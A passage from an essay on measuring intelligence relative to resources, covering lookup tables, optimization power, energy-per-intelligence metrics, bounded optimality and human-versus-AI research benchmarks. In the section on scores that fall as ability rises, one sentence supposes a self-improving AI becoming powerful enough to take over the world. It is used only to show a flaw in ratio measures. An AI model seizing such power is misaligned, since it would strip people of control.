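Another reply is that the intelligence lies in whatever filled the table. Someone or something had to work out a good answer for every entry, and the machine only replays that work. This explains why the table seems unintelligent even though its answers are clever, just as a recording of a great pianist can't itself play the piano. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) sets a ground rule for the thought experiment that no group of sentient beings may create the table by acting out responses to all possible inputs, which excludes one version of this reply.

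The reply has a gap, because a table could in principle come about by pure chance, with no intelligence behind it. This is so unlikely that it hardly matters in practice. A more serious problem for Legg and Hutter is that the reply attributes the intelligence to whoever filled the table, who might have died long ago. Their formula gives the high score to the table itself, because the table achieves the results.

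*Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees with Block that his machine lacks intelligence, but argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour is enough to show this, without looking inside. That argument would be hard to extend to a table that matched an intelligent agent in every environment of Legg and Hutter's formula, because the two would behave identically.

The table is also the reverse of Ethereum, because it achieves everything with almost no computation per answer. The hypothetical cases give these rankings:

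| Comparison | More computation applied | More achieved | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and a rat with human abilities | human, probably | equal | rat |
| Third-grade supercomputer and second-grade phone | supercomputer | supercomputer | phone, probably |
| Lookup table and the person it imitates | person | equal | person, because the table needs so much memory |

### Wang's definition

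The computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) defines intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources." He means that an intelligent system has roughly constant speed and memory, new tasks can arrive at any moment, and answers lose value with delay. The system must also cope with whatever anyone tells it or asks of it, even when this conflicts with what it already believes.

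"Insufficient" is stronger than "limited". A pocket calculator has very limited resources, but they are sufficient for arithmetic, and it accepts no other tasks. Wang thinks that even bounded optimality, which asks for the most successful behaviour possible with the available information and computation, doesn't take insufficiency far enough. For him the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which people call instinct in animals and computation in computers.

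Wang defines adaptation as an attempt to use past experience to deal with the future, and the attempt counts as adaptive even if it fails because the world changes. Legg and Hutter would partly agree, as another of their examples shows. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Each "yes" earns the player the note, so by the 13th note a sensible player says "yes", and the man pulls out a gun and shoots him. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said "no" and lived. Legg and Hutter allow for such bad luck by averaging performance over all environments, while Wang judges a system's choices against its own past experience.

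Wang rejects both halves of their dilemma. He thinks mentioning limits isn't superfluous, because theorists often ignore them, as in AIXI. He also sees nothing wrong with excluding a machine with unlimited resources. His online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, argues that systems with and without resource limits have fundamentally different properties, and that giving a limited system more and more resources need not make it resemble an unlimited one. If a machine has sufficient knowledge and resources for a task, he sees no need for the word "intelligence", since "computation" already describes what it does.

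He also disputes the premise behind the rat example. Every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied, and people don't usually think it intelligent to examine every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. The point about time is strong, because a pupil who takes a week over a one-hour exam doesn't deserve the same mark as one who finishes on time. Legg and Hutter could answer that meeting the time limit is part of what the pupil achieves. But in their formula nothing happens in the environment until the agent acts, so the formula would have to change before it could include a time limit like the exam's. When people call something intelligent, they seem to consider time but not brain size, so neither side is entirely right about how the word is ordinarily used.

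The lookup table isn't intelligent under Wang's definition, because it already has an answer for everything and never changes. This is true whether or not anyone could build it. His definition differs from efficiency-based intelligence because it describes the conditions under which a system must work and how the system responds to them, but doesn't measure how much the system achieves with a given amount of resources.

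It also ties intelligence less closely to success. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts. Most people would call a chess master's move intelligent when the master sees the right move at a glance, even though the master may be adapting very little at that moment.

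The two definitions can lead to different verdicts on current AI. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in Nature in which four researchers conclude that some artificial systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Under Legg and Hutter's definition, checking that conclusion would only require measuring how well the systems perform across a wide range of tasks, while Wang's would also require finding out whether they keep adapting when they meet problems for which they have no ready method. A language model whose parameters stay fixed after training can still adapt to what it reads during a conversation, but it can't use what it learned in later conversations unless it can store it.

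## Dividing achievement by the resources used

Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence by dividing achievement by the resources used. Wasted computation therefore lowers an agent's score, which it doesn't do under Legg and Hutter's formula. A ratio measure like this needs a number for achievement, and Yudkowsky based his on how rare a mind's results are.

### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's term for a mind's power to bring about the outcomes it prefers is optimization power. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) explains how to calculate it. List every possible outcome and rank them all by the mind's own preferences. Then count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the mind reached. The optimization power in bits is

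log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one reached).

If one possible outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one the mind achieved, the mind has exerted 10 bits of optimization, because 2^10 = 1,024. A target of one in a million takes about 20 bits. Yudkowsky applies the idea to a Toyota Corolla. The Corolla is highly optimized, because almost none of the ways to arrange its atoms would make a working car. It isn't optimal, because a few arrangements would make a better car.

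The measure can compare minds that want different things, because it ranks outcomes by each mind's own preferences. But an observer has to infer those preferences, and could credit almost anything with great power by choosing preferences to fit the outcome. A random-looking sequence of 30 coin flips would be a 30-bit achievement for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. To guard against this, Yudkowsky assumes a goal only when doing so helps to predict what happens next.

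Rarity also differs from difficulty. A reader named Toby compared two tasks that each require ten million zeros and ones as output. In the first, all the digits must be the same, and in the second, they must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Only two outputs solve the first task, so solving it counts as 9,999,999 bits. Far more outputs solve the second, so it counts for less, although it seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people immediately think of a short program that solves it, and that somebody who could only guess at random would find the song easier. He's right about random guessing, but he thereby concedes that the number of bits doesn't measure how much thought a task needs.

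### Evolution and the engineers

Yudkowsky divided optimization power by the resources used, mainly because he didn't want natural selection to look as intelligent as people. Evolution has produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, but *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) argues that engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would make products far superior to anything in biology. A reader of *Optimization* also pointed out that if resources don't count, the best method is usually to try every possibility.

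Yudkowsky's own example shows a weakness of the division. One mind gets 40 bits from a trillion floating-point operations, and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both score 40 bits per trillion operations, but he suspects that the second is better designed. Comparing them with random guessing supports him. Guessing would need about 2^40 tries, or 1.1 trillion, to reach a 40-bit target, so if each guess took one operation, the first mind would be hardly better than chance. An 80-bit target would need about 1.2 × 10^24 guesses, 600 billion times the number of operations the second mind used.

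The ratio can also change even if the method stays the same. A random guesser that keeps its best result can expect about 10 bits from 1,024 tries and about 20 bits from a million, so its score falls from roughly 0.01 bits per try to 0.00002.

### Goertzel's formula

Ben Goertzel, whose variant of universal intelligence adjusts for resources, defined it in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) and called it "efficient pragmatic general intelligence". The version in Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) is

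Π_Eff(π) = Σ [ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(T) × η(Q) ÷ Q] × V(π, μ, g, T),

where the sum runs over all environments, goals, time spans and amounts of resources. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, and ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ.
- γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment.
- τ(T) is 1 if T is a sensible length of time over which to judge that goal in that environment, and 0 if it isn't.
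- Q is the amount of resources used, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses that amount on this goal in this environment and time.
- V is the reward the agent can expect.

Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, whereas Goertzel lets the user choose the weights. A user could therefore judge a household robot mostly by tasks in houses.

Suppose an agent has only one environment, one goal and one time span, and expects a reward of 0.8. Half the time it uses 2 units of resources, and half the time 8. Goertzel's formula gives it a score of 0.8 × (0.5/2 + 0.5/8) = 0.25. This is higher than the 0.16 obtained by dividing 0.8 by the average use of 5 units, because the formula gives more weight to attempts that use fewer resources.

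This can give odd results if η includes failed attempts. Suppose an agent gives up after using 1 unit half the time and gets no reward, and the other half it uses 100 units and gets the full reward of 1. Its expected reward is 0.5, and its score is 0.5 × (0.5/1 + 0.5/100), or about 0.25. An agent that always uses 100 units and always succeeds scores only 0.01. The formula multiplies the average reward by the average of 1/Q, so failures that use few resources raise the score for successes that use many. Counting only the resources used in successful attempts would avoid this.

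Goertzel combines memory, time and energy into a single number, Q, for simplicity. He also suggests treating low use of each resource as a separate goal instead of dividing. A user would then look for agents that can't improve on one goal without doing worse on another. This avoids having to decide how to weigh a gigabyte of memory against a second of time, but it usually leaves several agents unranked relative to each other.

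### Intelligence and energy

Energy is a convenient resource to divide by, because people can measure it in a laptop, a data centre or a brain. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, puts it on top of the fraction:

Φ = P ÷ I.

P is the system's power use in watts, and I is its score on a fixed list of tasks, weighted by difficulty. A lower Φ is better. Perrier derives a minimum for it from Landauer's principle, the physical law that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B T ln 2 joules of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Perrier then assumes that a system's intelligence can be at most y times the number of its irreversible operations, meaning those that destroy information. It follows that

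Φ ≥ (k_B T ln 2 × F) ÷ (y × t),

where t is the running time and F is how many times the theoretical minimum of energy the hardware uses.

The bound separates two ways to save energy. Better hardware lowers F, and a better algorithm raises y by getting more intelligence from each irreversible operation. In a theoretical example without measurements, Perrier considers the same neural network on an ordinary processor, a graphics chip and a neuromorphic chip, which updates only the artificial neurons that are active. F falls from each chip to the next, and so does Φ. The assumption about y is the weakest part of the argument. Perrier argues for it on the grounds that planning involves merging imagined futures and overwriting memories, but he says it is unclear how widely the approach applies. Without a value for y, the bound cannot be calculated for any real system.

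Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured how much of the work of large models in data centres could move to small language models on people's own computers. They tested more than 20 small models and eight kinds of chip on over a million questions, made up of 500,000 real chat requests, 500,000 reasoning problems and about 38,500 questions from two standard knowledge tests. Software recorded each chip's power use every 50 milliseconds. Their main measure is the share of correct answers divided by the average power in watts. Chat requests have no single right answer, so an answer to one counted as correct if another language model judged it at least as good as a much larger model's.

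The table gives their results for the best small model and local chip of each year. The last column is the share of correct answers divided by the accuracy per watt.

| Year | Model and chip | Correct answers | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B, Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | about 290 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | about 270 W |
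| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B, Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | about 170 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models, which matches the rise in correct answers, and a factor of 1.7 to better hardware, which matches the fall in power. The split is approximate because a chip's power use also depends on the model it runs.

Watts measure how fast a chip uses energy, so accuracy per watt doesn't reflect how long an answer takes. If one chip is as accurate as another and draws half the power but takes three times as long, it uses 50% more energy per answer, yet its accuracy per watt is twice as high. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also divide accuracy by the energy used per question, in joules. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold in 16 months. Hardware contributed a factor of 5.9, because newer chips also answer faster.

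Other tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues show that a ratio can change a lot when the answers hardly change. Handling 64 questions at once instead of one raised a data-centre chip's accuracy per joule 11- to 20-fold. Storing each number inside Qwen3-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in 4 bits instead of 16 lowered its accuracy on graduate-level questions from 54.5% to 49.0%. Its energy use fell by a factor of 3.23, so its accuracy per joule nearly tripled. An iPhone running at about 12 watts had roughly seven times the accuracy per watt of workstation chips, but they recommend phones only for the lightest questions.

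These effects are useful in a measure that helps engineers decide where to run a model. They are a problem if the ratio is meant to measure intelligence, because a model doesn't become ten times as intelligent when more people use it at once.

### Scores that fall as ability rises

Critics of Yudkowsky's ratio ask whether it makes an ant more intelligent than a mouse. A mouse can do far more, but its brain is also vastly larger. If the mouse achieved 100 times as much with 300 times the resources, the ant would score three times as high. Most people would find that absurd, and it conflicts with the usual definitions of intelligence in psychology. A defender of the ratio could accept the result and say that ants make remarkably good use of very few resources, but, as with Legg and Hutter's rat, few people would call that intelligence.

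The same problem arises when one system grows. Suppose an engineer doubles an AI's optimization power by tripling its resources. Its score falls to two-thirds of what it was. After ten such steps, the AI has 1,024 times its original power and 59,049 times its original resources, so its score is less than 2% of the original. The AI might by then be powerful enough to take over the world, but by this measure, it would be far less intelligent than the harmless system it grew from.

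Systems A and B show the effect with smaller numbers. On 10 units, B solves 20% of the tasks, or 2 percentage points per unit. On 1,000 units it solves 80%, or 0.08 points per unit. A's ratio falls from 4 to 0.05. When both systems run on the same budget, dividing by it doesn't change their order. The ratio gives a different ranking only when the budgets differ, and then it usually strongly favors the system with the smaller one. In an extreme case, a program that picks answers at random on a test with ten options per question gets about 10% right with almost no computation, so its ratio could be higher than any language model's.

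One reply is that a sensible agent should gain at least in proportion to its resources. With three times the resources, it can repeat what it did before three times, or perhaps find something better to do. The counter-reply is that machine-learning algorithms usually gain less than this, and mathematicians have proved that for many problems no algorithm can avoid this. For example, halving the typical error of an average of random samples requires four times as many samples.

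Each side is right about a different kind of work. An agent that can reach 10 bits on one task can triple its resources and reach 10 bits on each of three separate tasks, for a total of 30 bits. But a random guesser that makes three times as many guesses at one task gains only about 1.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 3. Copying an agent helps much more with many separate tasks than with a single hard one, and people usually have hard problems in mind when they ask how intelligent something is.

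An AI can also be powerful even if its ratio of achievement to resources is falling. *Complexity no Bar to AI* accepts that many algorithms need steeply more computing power for larger problems, but argues that AI need not stay weak as a result, partly because a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionately large return. An AI's results could therefore matter more and more even if each further improvement requires more computation.

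Defenders of the ratio can avoid one of its odd results by counting only the resources that an agent uses, not all those it has. Somebody who can solve a problem for five dollars then doesn't score lower after receiving a million, because they can still solve it for five. This doesn't help with B, which uses all 1,000 units to solve 80% of the tasks.

### Hanson's production function

The economist Robin Hanson objected to this division as soon as Yudkowsky proposed it as part of his definition of intelligence. He recommended what economists call a production function, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of all its inputs and features. A factory's inputs might be workers, machines and electricity, while a mind's might be computation, memory, data and time, with its design among its features. The function can then be used to work out the partial derivative for each input,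 which is the rate at which output would rise with a little more of that input while everything else stayed the same.

Yudkowsky asked whether a partial derivative was any less naive than the simple ratio, since it also divides an output by a resource. The derivative divides only the extra output by the extra resource, which can give quite a different answer. Under the formulas given earlier for A and B, the next unit of compute at a budget of 10 adds about 0.2 percentage points to A and 1.3 to B. At 1,000 units it adds about 0.002 and 0.013. B always gains six times as much from a little more compute, even on the small budget where A solves twice as many tasks. The simple ratio doesn't show this, and an owner deciding which system to expand needs to know it.

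Hanson admitted that it would be hard to decide which inputs and tasks to group together, and which features of a system to count as its intelligence. Yudkowsky saw further problems. Economists can add up very different goods by using market prices, but those prices depend on traders' judgments, which may be poor. Information is especially hard to value, because a second copy of a file adds almost nothing to the first. If a writer draws on a thousand memories to produce one essay, it isn't clear how much of any resource the writer has used.

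He also discussed the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's idea that a well-run mind should divide its computing power so that moving a little of it from one task to another would bring no gain. The mind's choices would then show what each resource is worth to it. But an outsider who sees a mind trade two units of processing for one unit of memory can't tell whether memory is worth twice as much or whether the mind uses processing badly. The outsider would first need to know how intelligent the mind is.

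Yudkowsky conceded most of Hanson's point. He called dividing by resources "very naive" and "handwaving", meant to tell people to pay attention to resources. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of minds unranked. Under the natural rule, one mind ranks above another if it achieves more without using more of any resource, or achieves as much with less.

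Running A and B on both budgets gives four results, which form six pairs. The rule ranks only two of these pairs, placing A above B on 10 units of compute and B above A on 1,000. In each of the other four, the run that solves more tasks also uses more compute. The rule doesn't rank the ant and the mouse either.

So far, evolution has used far more resources than human engineers, but it has also made things that they can't. Yudkowsky's claim is about what engineers would achieve with evolution's resources, which nobody has observed. The claim is plausible because engineers have made so much progress in a few centuries, but it rests on a guess about how their performance would change as their resources grew.

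### Allowing for rising costs

A ratio can allow for diminishing returns if its formula includes how fast costs rise. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a language model from the developer InfiX AI, does this with a measure called intelligence per compute. Let S be a model's average test score, from 0 to 1, and let C be the compute used in pretraining. The report assumes that each small improvement in the score costs more when the model has already used a lot of compute and when few errors remain:

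dC/dS = C ÷ (a × (1 − S)).

The number a determines how fast the cost rises, and a smaller a means steeper costs. Solving the equation gives C = K(1 − S)^(−1/a). K depends only on the training method, and a better method has a lower K. Intelligence per compute is 1/K, or

(1 − S)^(−1/a) ÷ C.

With a = 0.5, halving the share of wrong answers takes four times the compute. A model that scores 0.5 at a cost of 1 gets (0.5)^(−2) ÷ 1 = 4. A model that scores 0.75 at a cost of 4 gets (0.25)^(−2) ÷ 4, which is also 4. Simple division would give them 0.5 and about 0.19. The new formula treats the second model as what the same method produces with a larger budget, so its score doesn't fall. With other values of a, the two models no longer tie:

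| Value of a | Compute needed to halve the errors | Score 0.5 at cost 1 | Score 0.75 at cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 16 times | 16 | 64 |

The value of a therefore determines which of these models ranks higher. InfiX AI estimated it from the open models in its comparison by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of their error rates against the logarithm of their compute. This is much better than choosing a number arbitrarily, and it gives the measure a clear meaning. If one model has eight times the intelligence per compute of another, the second model's method would need eight times the compute to reach the same score, provided the assumed curve is right.

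But the models used for the fit come from different companies, with different data and designs. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, errors will fall faster with compute across these models than they would for any single method, and the estimate of a will be too high. Training models of many sizes with the same method would give a better estimate. InfiX AI did this for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and found that it fell in proportion to C^(−0.0597). On that trend, halving the loss would take about 110,000 times the compute. Loss isn't the same as the share of wrong answers, so this exponent can't simply replace a, but it shows how steeply the compute needed can rise.

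By this measure, InfiX-V1's base model has about eight times the intelligence per compute of the next best model. It averages 80.6% on 23 tests, almost the same as the 80.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger Chinese model. When two models score nearly the same, the comparison depends mostly on compute, and the value of a matters little. It matters more when the gap is larger. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash averages 79.3%, which is 1.3 points below InfiX-V1. With a = 0.5, that lead would raise InfiX-V1's intelligence per compute by 14% relative to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With a = 0.1, it would nearly double it.

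The factor of eight is also much larger than the savings in the report's controlled experiments. InfiX AI's main idea is to start with a small model and enlarge it during training. In the experiments, adding layers once reached the same loss as training at full size from the start, with about 20% less compute. InfiX-V1 was enlarged in four steps, and four savings of that size would give a factor of only about 2.4. Better training data may explain part of the rest. Another possible reason is that developers often train a fairly small model for longer than is efficient, so that it will need less compute when used. Intelligence per compute includes the compute for this extra training but not the compute saved in use.

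## Comparing minds on the same budget

InfiX AI's formula for comparing models trained at different costs relies on an assumption about how fast costs rise. Testers can avoid that assumption by giving both minds the same budget. The result holds only for that budget, so for a full comparison, testers repeat the test at many budgets and plot each mind's performance against budget.

### Curves that cross

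A performance curve shows how the output of Hanson's production function changes as only one input varies. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, testers usually compare systems at one fixed level of spending.

Fixing the budget works well when scores level off early, because any reasonable budget then gives nearly the same scores. It works badly when scores keep rising as the budget grows. METR cites AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, which solved close to 0% of its problems with one attempt at each, over 15% with a thousand attempts and over 30% with a million. A score for AlphaCode therefore means little without the number of attempts.

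One mind is more efficient overall than another only if its curve is never lower and is higher somewhere. Neither A nor B is more efficient overall, because A solves more of the tasks below about 63 units and B solves more above that. A third system that solved 45% of the tasks on 10 units and 85% on 1,000, and stayed above both curves in between, would be more efficient than either over that range.

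An engineer could build such a rival partly from A and B, using A's method on budgets below 63 units and B's method above that. The combined system would never do worse than either. Good chess players do something similar when they rely on quick recognition in a five-minute game and calculate much further in a five-hour one. Efficiency over a wide range of budgets may depend partly on knowing when to change methods.

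METR also describes a way to compare systems without choosing a budget. The user assigns a value to each percentage point of score, and each system runs on the amount of compute that gives it the largest surplus of value over compute used. Suppose a point is worth 5 units of compute. By the formulas given earlier, A then does best on about 11 units, with a surplus of 190, and B does best on about 65 units, with a surplus of 157. If a point is worth 20 units, A's largest surplus is 820 and B's is 989. The ranking therefore depends on the value the user assigns to a point.

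### The best program for a given machine

In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian used a fixed budget to define a standard for a single mind. They called a program bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. In symbols, the program p* is bounded optimal if

V(p*, M, E) ≥ V(p, M, E) for every program p that machine M can run,

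where E is the environment and V is the value of the results that M can expect to achieve there. Unlike the environments in Legg and Hutter's formula, E can change while the machine is still computing.

Russell and Subramanian illustrated their idea with a simple model of automated mail sorting. To add some numbers, suppose a letter arrives every two seconds. One program reads an address in one second and is right 70% of the time, while another takes three seconds and is right 95% of the time. The slower program misses its deadline on every letter, so the faster one is better. On a machine twice as fast, the slower program needs only 1.5 seconds and becomes the better choice. The best program therefore depends on the machine's speed.

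Bounded optimality measures how well a mind uses the machine it runs on, which isn't the same as how intelligent it is. A thermostat's chip can run so few programs that its makers may well have found the best one. The human brain presumably doesn't run the best program it could, but a person is still more intelligent than a thermostat. Bounded optimality can therefore compare two programs on the same machine, but it can't rank the intelligence of a thermostat against that of a brain.

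Bounded optimality is also very hard to verify, because a machine of any size can run far too many programs to check. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if speeding up the machine by some fixed factor would let the program do as well as the best one, however hard the environment becomes. This is easier to prove, but a program can meet the standard even if it needs a machine ten times as fast to match the best one. People comparing two leading AI models want to know about differences of that size.

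### A bias that saves thinking

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea to people and call it resource-rational analysis. A researcher describes the problem a person faces, the mental steps available, and the time and effort each step takes. The researcher then works out which strategy best balances accuracy against time and effort, and compares it with what people do.

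One of their cases is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to the first number they consider. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then guessed what percentage of the United Nations' members were African. The median guess was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

Lieder, Griffiths and their colleagues explain this as a sensible decision to stop thinking. In their account, a person starts from the anchor and adjusts the estimate in small steps. Each step takes time, and later steps improve the estimate less than earlier ones. Suppose the anchor is 40 points from the right answer, each step halves the error, and a step is worth its time only if it removes more than 3 points of error. The person should then stop after three steps, with 5 points of error left, because a fourth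 step would remove only 2.5.

| Steps taken | Remaining error | Cost of time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 12 | 14.5 |

The best choice is to stop after three steps, when the estimate is still 5 points too close to the anchor. A fourth step would reduce the error by 2.5 points but add a 3-point penalty. If the penalty were 6 points per step, the best choice would be to stop after two steps, with an error of 10 points.

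The theory therefore predicts that bias increases with the penalty for taking time and decreases with the penalty for making errors. Lieder, Griffiths and their colleagues tested this in two experiments published in 2018, varying the two penalties separately. People adjusted their estimates less when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher.

A common worry about such explanations is that a researcher who can freely choose how heavily to penalize thinking can make almost any mistake look sensible. The experiments partly address this, because the researchers set the penalties before they saw the results. But they show only that people think less when the penalty is higher, and people could do that while still stopping a step too early every time.

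### Why human minds suit human budgets

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) extends the argument from one bias to human intelligence as a whole. Griffiths argues that three limits shape the problems people face, and that many of the abilities we consider intelligent are ways of coping with them.

People have limited time to learn. They must learn some things quickly to survive and everything else within one lifetime, which is less than a million hours. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. AI developers, by contrast, can collect more data. GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Griffiths calculates that a person would have to talk without a break for over 5,000 years to say that much.

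Griffiths thinks people break problems into smaller goals because each person's computation is limited to one brain of fixed capacity. A machine with enough computation can plan all the way to the end, and Go experts have found some AI moves alien because they couldn't see what the moves were for. His clearest example is the Rubik's cube. Computers have found the shortest solution from every starting position, never more than 20 moves, but storing these solutions takes a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers use methods that need about 50 moves but fit in a short booklet. The table is better only when moves are scarcer than memory.

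Human communication is limited because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths sees teaching, language, writing and division of labour as ways around this limit. An AI system may not need them, because it can pass on what it has learned by copying its parameters.

If Griffiths is right, crossing curves should be common when people and machines compete. A mind adapted to one brain and one lifetime should do well on small budgets of data and computation but may be unable to use large ones, while a machine designed for huge budgets may do badly on small ones. His argument is less useful for explaining what sets people apart from other animals because, as he acknowledges, every animal faces the same three limits. A chimpanzee also has one brain and a short life, but chimpanzees didn't invent writing, so something besides the limits must explain why people found these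 particular ways around them.

### Two ways to score a whole curve

A single score can still reflect more of the curve than performance at one budget. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) suggests scoring a system by the straight-line distance on the graph between its point and the nearest point on the frontier, which consists of the best results any known system achieves at each cost. A lower score is better. Csaky also wants the cost to include the energy used in pretraining. The proposal has no supporting measurements yet.

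If A and B were the only known systems, the frontier between 10 and 1,000 units would follow A's curve up to 63 units and B's after that. A on 10 units and B on 1,000 are both on the frontier, so both would score zero. The other two runs are harder to score, because the distance depends on how the graph weighs cost against performance:

| Run | Tenfold cost counts as 10 percentage points | Tenfold cost counts as 100 percentage points |
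|---|---|---|
| A on 1,000 units | 9.5 | 29 |
| B on 10 units | 20 | 20 |

A's run is closer to the frontier on the first scale and B's is closer on the second, though the results are the same. Csaky mentions that comparing each run with the frontier at the same number of units avoids this problem. A is then 30 points short on 1,000 units, and B is 20 points short on 10 units.

A distance of zero from the frontier means only that nobody has found a better system. The frontier is a practical substitute for Russell and Subramanian's best possible program, which is usually impossible to identify. When a better system appears, the frontier moves and older systems get worse scores even though they haven't changed.

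In *I.G* (2018), the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo asks how a mind with limited resources can be general if it has to give priority to some problems. He calls a mind general if it can do all kinds of tasks up to some level of difficulty, even if it fails at everything harder. He measures its capability by how high that level is.

He plots the share of tasks that a mind solves, s(h), against their difficulty, h. The measures are

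capability = ∫ s(h) dh,

spread = √(2 ∫ h × s(h) dh − capability²), and

generality = 1 ÷ spread.

Capability is the area under the curve. Spread is zero if the mind solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, and it grows as failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones become more common.

Suppose one mind solves every task up to difficulty 10 and none above. Its capability is 10, its spread is √(2 × 50 − 100) = 0, and its generality is infinite. A second mind solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 20. Its capability is also 10, but its spread is √(2 × 100 − 100) = 10, so its generality is 0.1. If the tasks are spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 20, both minds solve half of them and would get the same score on an ordinary test.

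In a test of 496 people on 23 maze puzzles of graded difficulty, capability had almost no correlation (0.03) with generality, or how evenly a person's successes were distributed. Some people solved many mazes, including hard ones, but failed at easy ones.

The results depend, though, on how difficulty is defined. Hernández-Orallo notes that even switching to a logarithmic scale changes the area under the curve. When researchers applied the measures to 419 programs that identify species of iris, the most capable program was a neural network under one definition of difficulty and a much simpler statistical method under another.

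If difficulty means the resources needed to find a solution, these measures fit well with performance curves. A mind then has a separate difficulty curve for each budget, and a larger budget may let it solve harder tasks, solve easy ones it had missed, or both. The figures for A and B don't include task difficulty, so B's rise from 20% to 80% could come from either kind of improvement.

### People and AI agents on equal budgets

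METR's RE-Bench (2024) compared human experts with AI agents on seven open-ended machine-learning research tasks. When both had two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The two curves crossed, as A's and B's do, with the agents in A's position.

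METR (2026) later proposed measuring an agent's ability by this crossing point, called the expenditure horizon. It is the amount of money at which people and the agent make equal progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it, so a long horizon means that the agent keeps up with people even on large budgets.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, METR estimated horizons between zero and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent gains disappeared when METR retested their programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements but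 then largely ran out of ideas. The Decoder, a technology news site, compared these horizons with the roughly $250,000 of human effort put into the contest and pointed out that METR had tested only older models.

An agent that beats a person on a budget of $1,000 often can't double its lead with a second $1,000. METR explains this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. The agent quickly picks all the apples it can reach, so none are left for a second run. People pick more slowly but can reach higher apples.

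*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) found no such limit for the newest models. It tested one part of research skill, the ability to choose useful experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It used eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and adjusting existing models. The person or model under test only described experiments. A separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, so that programming skill would matter less.

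Each attempt had a budget of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip, and 120 hours of total time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They tested 20 models, with six attempts per task, and compared how much chip time people and models needed to reach the same score. If the best expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

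Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison puts the model at a disadvantage in one respect, because it uses the average of the model's attempts but the best of the experts'. The figure is also partly indirect, because a direct comparison can't measure how far a model exceeds the best human score. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with the slightly older Opus 5.0, then converted the results to the human scale.

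In the same attempts, Opus 5.5's final scores averaged 1.14 on a scale where a weak starting solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. A system can be 2.3 times as efficient but score only 14% better because scores rise more slowly as the budget grows. For example, if every tenfold increase in compute added 20 points, a system that needed half the compute for the same result would score only about 6 points higher on an equal budget.

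The choice of measure also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. The efficiency of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Their final score has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. Both trends come from the same experiments, so the claim that AI research ability is doubling every three months depends on measuring it by efficiency.

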